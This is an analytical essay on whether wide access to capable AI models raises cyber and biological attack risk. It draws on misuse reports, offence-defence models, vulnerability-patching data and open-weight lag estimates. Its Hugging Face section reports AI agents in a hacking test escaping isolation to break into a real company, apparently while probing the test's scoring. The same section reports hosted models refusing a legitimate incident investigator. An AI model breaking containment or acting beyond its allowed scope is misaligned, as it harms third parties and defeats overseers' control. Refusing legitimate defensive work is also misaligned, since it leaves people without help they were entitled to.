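AI is clearly helping spies and criminals carry out attacks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used its Claude Code tool to carry out attacks, not just to get advice. Fortune (2025) reported the details that November. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a Russian-speaking spy who had automated much of his work with AI and targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also described suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group long known for large data thefts. One of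 them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. He also copied login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Spies and established criminals would have attacked without AI, so these cases show an increase in what each attacker can do, not in the number of attackers. Anthropic claims that AI is also enabling other people to attack. It says that individual criminals and a politically motivated hacker ran campaigns against several victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled people. The hacker used stolen keys to an AI service.

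*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looked for the same trend in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account on the user's intentions and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or likely damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. More people with low or moderate skill were using AI inside networks they had already broken into, not just to prepare attacks. Skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score.

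This suggests that AI is making less skilled attackers more dangerous, but it doesn't show that they are new attackers. We can't tell from a banned account whether its owner was a criminal before AI or would have become one anyway. Guru and colleagues chose accounts they had enough detail about, and they accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. Most users in the sample were still writing malicious software or disguising it. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

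Tests of AI models measure how much a model could help an attacker, not how many people will use that help. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading models completed apprentice-level computer security tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. That is a large gain for someone who couldn't do an apprentice's work before, but it mainly saves time for an experienced criminal.

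The banned accounts also show that attackers don't need the newest models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, between December 2025 and August 2026. Every case it describes involved an older or weaker model. The stricter safeguards on Fable and Mythos may have worked, or Anthropic may have missed the people who got past them.

### Multiplying the three factors

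The table below uses this evidence to estimate p for a biological catastrophe. The inputs are illustrative, and the ranges are deliberately wide. The table assumes that holders can use the model without working safeguards, and that their wishes, attempts and chances of success don't depend on one another.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of holders who want mass harm (w) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
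| Share of those who try in a year (a) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of attempts that succeed (s) | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe, 1,000 holders | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe, 100 million holders | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The first two factors together give the yearly rate of attempts. The low estimate is one per 10 billion holders, close to the historical rate of biological attacks. The high estimate is one per million, slightly above the rate at which pilots crashed their planes. The middle value of w is Bostrom's guess of one in a million, though he thought the true share was probably higher.

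The range for s is harder to justify. If the true success rate were above about 9%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophe in 33 attacks, so 10% is a reasonable upper limit for the past, though it may be too low for the future. Many of those attackers also weren't trying to kill thousands of people, so their failure to do so is weak evidence. The lower limit is based on a hypothetical novice who has a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work, as in the trial, and a 10% chance of getting past each of three further obstacles. His overall chance would be 0.005%, and it could easily be lower.

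Success (s) is the most uncertain of the three factors. With 100 million holders and the other two factors at their middle values, changing either w or a from low to high moves the yearly risk from 0.01% to 1%, while changing s moves it from 0.001% to 9.5%. On a logarithmic scale, s accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, because its range spans four orders of magnitude and the others span two each. Better evidence about whether attacks succeed would therefore narrow the estimate most. It is also easier to get, because researchers can run laboratory trials but can't use surveys to find out how many people want to start a pandemic.

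The number of holders matters a great deal too. For 1,000 people chosen at random, the risk is tiny even with pessimistic inputs.

But a developer wouldn't choose its first 1,000 users at random. If they were all expert virologists who attacked as often as pilots crash planes, and one attempt in ten succeeded, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 15,000, higher than every other figure in the 1,000-holder row except the worst case. A small, skilled group can pose as much risk as a much larger group of novices. AI would add only part of that risk, though, because many of these virologists could do the damage without it.

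The middle column understates the average risk. If each range covers 95% of the plausible values, and those values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average yearly risk for 100 million holders is about 2%, roughly 20 times the middle value. Nearly all of that average comes from the unlikely cases in which s, w or a is much worse than expected. So someone can think that a catastrophe from wide access will probably never happen and still consider the risk unacceptable.

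If AI raised s by a factor of 1.4, the trial's estimate for a single task, the middle risk for 100 million holders would rise from 0.1% to 0.14%. A fivefold increase in s would raise it to 0.5%, or to about 2.5% if the better odds also made people five times as likely to try. The effect on how many people try gets little attention because laboratory trials can't measure it, since participants such as those in the Massachusetts trial take part because researchers pay them.

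Forecasters expected a smaller effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would become twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold improvement. The difference may be partly because laboratory accidents and experts can also cause such outbreaks, and helping novices doesn't affect either.

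A larger survey gave a higher estimate of the total danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts about the five years to late 2030. On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if companies and governments took practical precautions. That is about 2% a year, which matches the average above only by coincidence, because these experts also considered attacks by governments and counted $100 billion of financial damage as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert beliefs, not as measured frequencies.

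For ordinary computer crime, the same multiplication gives a number of crimes instead of a small probability. If one holder in 10,000 would extort money from a company, a fifth of those tried in a given year and a tenth of them succeeded, 100 million holders would produce about 200 successful extortionists a year. These inputs are also invented, but no plausible values bring the result close to zero. The three factors leave out how many victims each attacker reaches. The ShinyHunters affiliate reached about 200 organisations through one software company. If AI makes that normal, the damage could grow enormously even if AI draws no one new into crime.

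## Whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the target's defences as well as the attacker's skill. AI can improve both, so wider access could lower the share of attacks that succeed, even if more people attack. The term "offence-defence balance" refers to whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more once both have it.

### The break-even condition

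Suppose there are n holders, each makes r attempts a year on average, and a share s of the attempts succeed. Then:

successful attacks a year = n × r × s

If the number of holders doubles and r stays the same, the number of attempts doubles. For the total to fall, the new chance of success s′ has to satisfy:

2n × r × s′ < n × r × s

Cancelling n and r leaves s′ < s/2, so the chance of success must fall by more than half.

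If 1,000 holders make one attempt a year for every 100 of them, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the ten attempts lead to two successful attacks a year on average. With 2,000 holders there are 20 attempts. If better defences cut the chance of success to 15%, successful attacks still rise to three. They fall below two only if the chance of success drops below 10%.

This condition is strict because it assumes newcomers attack as often as existing holders. If most attackers already have an equivalent tool, most newcomers are defenders and the condition is easier to meet.

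| Situation | Attempts a year | Successful attacks fall if the chance of success drops below |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 holders, newcomers attack as often as the first 1,000 | 20 | 10% |
| 2,000 holders, newcomers attack a tenth as often | 11 | 18.2% |
| 2,000 holders, attackers already had access and only defenders gain | 10 | 20% |

In the last row, any improvement in defence reduces the number of successful attacks. The security professionals who defended Fable in June had this case in mind because they believed adversaries already had capable models. Supporters of restriction usually have the first row in mind. In every row, existing attackers may also switch to the new model if it's better than what they had, and defences have to make up for that too.

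It also matters how quickly the chance of success falls as defenders gain access. Suppose attackers choose at random among 10,000 organisations. They succeed 20% of the time against an organisation without the model and 2% of the time against one with it. Any of the 10,000 can become a holder, and attackers again make one attempt a year for every 100 holders.

| Organisations with the model | Attempts a year | Average chance of success | Successful attacks a year |
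|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 18.2% | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 16.4% | 3.3 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 11% | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2% | 2.0 |

Successful attacks triple before they fall, because most targets are unprotected at first. But this example assumes that each defender protects only itself. If one holder repairs a flaw in a program that everyone uses, attacks become less likely to succeed against all 10,000 organisations.

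### When publishing a weakness helps security

Computer security experts often say there is no security through obscurity, but people were warned in the Second World War that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) asks how both can be right. He sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

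| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military and intelligence |

Swire thinks computer security often differs from military security because hackers can attack the same defence repeatedly and lose little each time. An army that finds a minefield by walking into it suffers heavy losses. A hacker can buy a copy of a popular program and attack it at home thousands of times, so keeping its design secret doesn't protect it for long. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) explains that Swire uses the letter L for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy does work well in some cases, however, such as surveillance.

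The open-source view assumes that disclosure hardly helps attackers, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people. Swire points out that any of these assumptions can fail. For instance, publishing a password helps an attacker without teaching defenders anything.

When Swire presented the paper on a security mailing list, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected to his conclusion that computer and physical security don't necessarily differ. Aitel replied that people notice if someone steals their chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. This makes repeated attacks even more useful to the attacker, who can learn from each attempt without the victim learning anything.

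An AI model that finds flaws makes secrecy less useful, since anyone with the model can probe obscure programs that nobody bothered to attack before, and can do so with little effort. But it also weakens Swire's assumption that openness hardly helps attackers. That assumption is plausible if the attackers are experts who would have found the flaw anyway, but much less plausible when the model finds it for a beginner.

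### Why lessons from software may not carry over

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Some critics also drew on computer security in their arguments. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the model, partly to show that an attacker could easily do the same. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn AI researchers against borrowing lessons from computer security without checking that they apply to AI.

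They argue that publication helps attackers only if they wouldn't have got the knowledge anyway and can use it. It therefore most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Ready-made attack code extends the zone to people with very little skill.

Defenders must also be able to use the knowledge, an effective solution must exist, and that solution must reach everyone who needs it. The last two conditions are relatively easy to meet in software, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet.

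Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system by hand in every affected building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but publishing such weaknesses was normal in his field, computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect many kinds of AI misuse to resemble the locks, because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used a fake voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that a software patch can't fix. Software that detects fake voices might help, but only if somebody monitors the calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

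AI can still help against this kind of fraud. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. This is one case, reported by the company that sells the model, but it suggests that defenders can sometimes stop an attack without removing the weakness.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were writing mainly about fake text and voices. The 2026 models find flaws in software, which defenders can patch, so by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria the case for access is stronger for these models than it was for GPT-2. That case depends on whether defenders can still patch everything when a model finds thousands of flaws at once.

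### When more searching favours attackers

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use a simple model of zero-days to work out whether attackers or defenders gain when both get better at finding flaws. Zero-days are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't.

Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random. Any flaw the attackers find has a D/N chance of being one that the defenders have found too, and the model assumes that defenders repair everything they find. On average, the attackers are left with:

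A × (1 − D/N)

The middle column below shows the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides find the same number of them. The last column adds the assumption that defenders repair in time only half of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
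| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the middle column, more searching by both sides helps the attackers at first and the defenders later. When each side has found only a few flaws, they are mostly different ones. Once each side has found most of the flaws, few are known only to the attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole border.

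The break-even condition applies here too. If both sides double their searching, attackers find twice as many flaws, so defenders benefit only if the share of flaws they miss falls by more than half. This happens only if each side was already finding more than a third of the flaws.

The last column, however, shows that unless defenders repair in time more than half of the flaws they find, more searching by both sides always leaves attackers with more usable flaws. In that case, giving everyone a better flaw-finding model would make things worse, no matter how good the model became.

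Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to the flaws the other finds. This may be roughly true when people search by hand. Their paper cites research suggesting that attackers and defenders seldom find the same flaw, though they don't consider it conclusive. If both sides use the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defenders. In the table, when each side finds two flaws, 1.6 remain usable on average. If both find the same two and the defenders repair them, none remain. This is a good argument for giving defenders the model that attackers have, provided the defenders use it promptly.

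The simple model leaves out the new flaws that developers keep introducing as they write new code. But a developer with a good enough tool could find most of these flaws before releasing the program, when attackers don't yet have a copy.

More effort doesn't always favour defenders in the end. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves give missile defence as a counterexample. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its missile, ten interceptors let through one of ten missiles on average, and 100 interceptors let through ten of 100, so the defenders never reach full coverage.

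### Holding every point

A defender may have thousands of computers to protect, while an attacker needs to break into only one. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, model this situation and find that having to defend many fronts puts the defender at a considerable disadvantage. With enough fronts, the defender gains nothing from fighting even if it has an advantage on every one, and it sometimes surrenders without trying to defend them.

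Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, solve the case without a built-in advantage exactly. Both sides decide how much effort to put into each of k targets. The defender's chance of holding a target equals the defender's share of the total effort put into it. Holding every target is worth V to the defender, and taking at least one is worth v to the attacker.

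If V is at least (k − 1) × v, both sides spread their effort evenly, and the defender spends V/v times as much as the attacker on each target. The chance that it holds all of them is:

(V / (V + v))ᵏ

If the defender has ten times as much at stake as the attacker, it holds a single target 91% of the time, all of five targets 62% of the time, and all of 11 targets 35% of the time. With more than 11, it sometimes gives up. With 50, it gives up about 80% of the time and holds them all about 7% of the time.

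Under this formula, if AI halves the effort both sides need, the result doesn't change, because each side's stake doubles relative to the effort required and V/v stays the same. If AI halves only the attacker's effort, the defender's chance of holding all five targets drops from 62% to 40%. If it halves only the defender's, that chance rises to 78%. A tool that helps both sides equally therefore doesn't make anyone safer in the model, but which side gets it first matters a great deal.

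Kovenock and colleagues tested the theory on 96 students at Purdue University, who played attackers and defenders of four targets for money. In theory, attackers should spread their effort over all four targets. In the experiment, they usually attacked one target or none, and they attacked all four less than a quarter of the time. As predicted, attackers with a larger prize spent more and won more often, while the defenders spent less. The students weren't criminals, but their choice of targets is a reason to doubt that attackers will follow the theory's equilibrium strategy.

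Garfinkel and Dafoe are more optimistic about defence than Clark and Konrad, mainly because they assume that repairs are permanent. Once a flaw is fixed, no amount of effort lets an attacker exploit it. In Clark and Konrad's model, more effort always improves the attacker's chances. Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption fits software flaws fairly well once people have installed the patch. Clark and Konrad's model is a better fit for stolen passwords and deceived employees, since an attacker can always try another employee.

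### What happened when researchers published flaws

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish a flaw at once, which presses the vendor to fix it, or to tell the vendor privately first. This is a smaller version of the dispute about access to AI, and researchers have measured the effects of both approaches.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined data from CERT/CC, an organisation that coordinates reports of flaws, and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and vendors fixed severe flaws sooner than minor ones.

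The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that plotted the group's data for 2001 to 2003, disputes the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. A simple plot can mislead if the flaws people publish immediately differ from those they report privately, such as by being harder to fix, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely too much on the 29-day figure.

Attackers also read disclosures of security flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham (2012), in *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws whose disclosure was more limited. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. The 2015 journal version, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, again finds faster spread.

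These results are compatible because instant disclosure can shorten the time before a patch while making each day of that time more dangerous. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to patch a flaw it heard about privately, and 31 days if the details were public. Publication then reduces the number of attacks before the patch only if attacks per day rise by less than 94%. If the private patch would take 120 days and the public one 91, the rise must be less than 32%. Neither group's published findings show whether publication increases or reduces attacks before the patch for a typical flaw.

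The studies are also an imperfect guide to AI. A disclosure makes one flaw public, whereas a model can find many unpublished flaws. Publicity speeds up patches by embarrassing vendors who could have acted sooner, but it won't do much to speed up volunteer maintainers who already have more reports than they can read.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders Mythos Preview, is the largest test so far of how much such a model helps defenders. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

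Mozilla controls its own code and can send repairs straight to its users. Much of the world's open-source software depends on volunteers, and there the results were much worse. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. These are the figures for flaws of high or critical severity:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported the flaw and rated it high or critical | 6,202 |
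| Outside security firms or Anthropic checked the report | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched it | 75 |

The stages overlap a little because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports. Over 90% of the 1,752 reports that people checked described real flaws, though many were less severe than the model had estimated. However, maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had told them about.

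Anthropic gives three reasons. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers had probably patched flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly by poor AI-generated reports from other people, so several asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If this average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slowest ones, and the true average is longer. Anthropic expected its scan to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software even if Mythos Preview found nothing more. Maintainers would have to patch about 150 a week to fix them all in six months.

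In June the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gave a wider count that probably includes less serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them (6%). These are early figures, and the share fixed may have risen a good deal since.

Schneier also complains that almost nobody had patched anything. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he calls the data "fishy" and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic says it can't publish details of unpatched flaws without putting users at risk. That is a good reason to withhold those details, but without them outsiders can't check most of the totals.

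If the figures are roughly right, they support Ee and Kraprayoon's point that AI has sped up finding flaws more than repairing them. Suppose each side needs 60 days to find a flaw. Attackers then need 20 days to write an exploit, while defenders need 60 to write a patch and get people to install it, so users are exposed for 40 days. If AI cuts finding the flaw and writing the exploit to one day each, but patching and installing still take 60, users are exposed for 59 days. Their exposure would be shorter than before only if patching and installing took less than 41 days.

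AI can also speed up patching. Companies used Anthropic's Claude Security tool with a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in about three weeks. Anthropic says this went faster than the open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code. Giving a model to people who can change the code therefore seems to help defence more than giving it to outsiders who can only report flaws.

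If both sides found all ten flaws in Garfinkel and Dafoe's example but defenders repaired only 14% of them, attackers would still have about 8.6 usable flaws. This assumes the May figure is permanent, which it probably isn't. But patching would have to improve several times over before wide access to better flaw-finding tools favoured defenders in this model.

Glasswing shows how much defenders can find with a head start, and how slowly some of them use that head start. It can't show what happens under wide access, because Anthropic kept the model from most potential attackers.

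### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI system broke into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data processing to run code on one of its machines. It then stole login credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered with the public models.

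Hugging Face first noticed the attack with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. The company then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It tried leading models through their developers' services, but the safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the services couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The model helped the company reconstruct the attack's timeline, identify which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, though such work usually takes days. Running the model locally also meant that the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

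Hugging Face didn't yet know who was responsible when it published this account on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

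Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was an accident rather than misuse. It is still useful evidence about defence, because investigators need the same kind of help whether or not anyone intended the attack.

The Hugging Face case shows that safeguards can stop a legitimate defender in the middle of an emergency, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how much harm the refusals did. Hugging Face had detected the attack before it tried the hosted models, and it doesn't report how much time it lost. Its business includes hosting open-weight models, so it has an interest in showing that they're useful, though it says its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

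The company advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. Selected access might also have worked, since Anthropic's lowest tier covers responding to attacks. But Hugging Face would have needed to be approved already and be willing to send the log to another company. A small hospital may have neither that approval nor the means to run a model as large as GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

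GLM-5.2 was already public, so attackers could use it both before and after the incident. Hugging Face's use of it therefore belongs in the last row of the break-even table, where attackers already have access and any help to defenders is a gain. It doesn't show that publishing the model was a good decision, because that also depends on the attacks people have carried out with it.

### Why biology is different

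Publishing a way to make a dangerous virus more contagious can help an attacker at once, though he still needs materials and laboratory skill, which few novices in the Massachusetts trial had. Defenders may have to wait months or years for a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that there is still no vaccine for HIV.

| | Flaw in popular software | New pathogen |
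|---|---|---|
| Developing a defence | Often weeks | Months or years, and sometimes nobody succeeds |
| Delivering it | Often automatic, over the internet | A dose for each person |
| Testing attacks | Cheap, private and repeatable | Slow, dangerous and likely to attract attention |
| Recovering from a successful attack | Often possible from backups | Impossible for those who die |

The third row matters for Swire's argument. Secrecy protects software poorly because hackers can keep trying until they find the flaw. Someone working on a pathogen can't run thousands of cheap trials, so a missing piece of knowledge may delay them for years. By Swire's reasoning, dangerous biology is closer to the military case than to the open-source one.

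The delay in defence can also be put into the break-even condition. Suppose wider access doubles the number of attempts at once, and defenders need T years to build a defence that then cuts the chance of success by 90%. Successful attacks run at twice the old rate until the defence is ready, and at a fifth of the old rate afterwards. After t years, the total is lower than it would have been without wider access or the new defence if:

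2T + 0.2(t − T) < t

This simplifies to t > 2.25T. If the defence takes two months, as it might for a software flaw, then after four and a half months wider access has reduced the total number of successful attacks. If it takes three years, the break-even point comes after six years and nine months.

Even that is too optimistic for a pandemic, because fewer attacks in the seventh year don't make up for an attack that killed millions in the second. The calculation also attributes the defence entirely to wider access. If a few approved laboratories could have developed the same vaccine in the same three years, wider access would only have added attempted attacks.

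Many defences against pandemics, such as better air filters and mask stockpiles, don't require knowing how to make a virus more contagious. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about nuclear weapons, where plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build a better bunker. Withholding the dangerous knowledge about viruses from the public therefore hinders defenders less than withholding a model that finds software flaws, because defenders need to find those flaws too.

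Some vaccine researchers do need this capability, and a developer can't always recognise them, as Anthropic's difficulty in judging whether five suspicious projects were legitimate shows. But there are far fewer of these researchers than people with a computer to protect, so a developer could check them one by one. The rest of the public would lose little protection by waiting for access.

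## Whether access can be kept restricted

A developer that gives its model to only 50 partners can't stop other developers from reaching the same capability. Suppose 100 organisations could build a dangerous model today, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and their number doubles every six months. After three years there would be 6,400 of them, and the yearly risk would rise from 1% to about 47%, even if the first developer never added another partner.

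What restriction can achieve therefore depends on how quickly a capability reaches other people, and on what it would take to slow that down.

### How falling costs spread a capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. They start from a simple relationship:

performance = A(H(money))

H gives the amount of computing that a sum of money buys, and A gives the performance of a model trained with that much computing. H increases over time as chips get cheaper, and A increases as training methods get more efficient.

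The *access effect* is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given sum buys better performance, so the biggest spenders' systems improve too.

For language models, one can estimate how fast the access effect works. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing a language model needs every 8.4 months. Together, these trends halve the cost of training about every six months. If a model costs $100 million to train today, as GPT-4 reportedly did in 2023, smaller budgets would be enough to match it after these delays:

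| Budget for computing | Time until it buys the same performance |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 year 9 months |
| $1 million | 3 years 5 months |
| $100,000 | 5 years 2 months |

The 8.4 months could plausibly be anything from 5.3 to 13, which would make the last figure about 3.5 to 7 years. The table also leaves out the cost of skilled staff.

The access effect will eventually give attackers the equivalent of today's best model, but by then the performance effect will have given somebody a better one. A defender such as a hospital benefits from that better model only if the model's developer shares it or uses it to repair software the hospital runs.

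Even then, a better model may not be enough. Pilz and colleagues point out that some skills have a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the richest developer now has almost no advantage at that task. Near a ceiling, the leading developer can still run more copies of its model than an attacker can. A ceiling is less worrying for software flaws, because repairs last, than in biology, where even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

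Dangerous models also don't always need large budgets. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. If a specialised model of that size turned out to be dangerous, the leading developers might not be the first to have it, and defenders might get no head start.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Most people who misuse a language model don't train it themselves, and open weights spare them that expense. So what usually matters most to defenders is how long it takes for an open-weight model to become about as capable as a leading closed model.

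Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated this lag at about three months in October 2025, according to its overview page *Open-weight models*. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in computer security using 70 short tasks, some of which need more than ten years' experience, and longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

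AISI warns that these results cover only computer security and don't support conclusions about other capabilities, so they can't be used to estimate how soon open-weight models will match closed ones in biology. AISI also didn't claim to know whether open-weight models would soon match the large improvements it saw in April from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August, nearly matched the restricted Mythos Preview on a test involving the Chrome browser, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the comparison and competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu AI.

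Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 was further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares it with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the company's best result for an open-weight model. But in separate tests of how well GLM-5.3 could find software flaws, code it had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successes Irregular reviewed, so its scores may exaggerate how well it would do on unfamiliar software. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code.

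A model can be months behind the leading models and still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox patches into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general figures, from 3 December. It measures an open-weight model's lag from the date a public closed model first matched its score. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind by early December, because the lag grows until someone releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

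| Source | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The real lags may be longer. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from hosting companies that run open-weight models badly.

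These lags could change, because they depend on a few companies continuing to publish their models' weights. Meta used to publish its leading models but kept Muse Spark closed. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes companies waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

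Governments can lengthen the lag too. The United States recently tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu reportedly postponed releases as a result. Closed developers have also made it harder to train a rival model on their models' outputs. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports a forecast that the lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. But DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei chips, which would make American controls less effective.

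### Leaks, stolen accounts and theft

People also get access that a developer never meant to give them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of collecting customers' login details from public websites, using them to get into AI services, and reselling the access.

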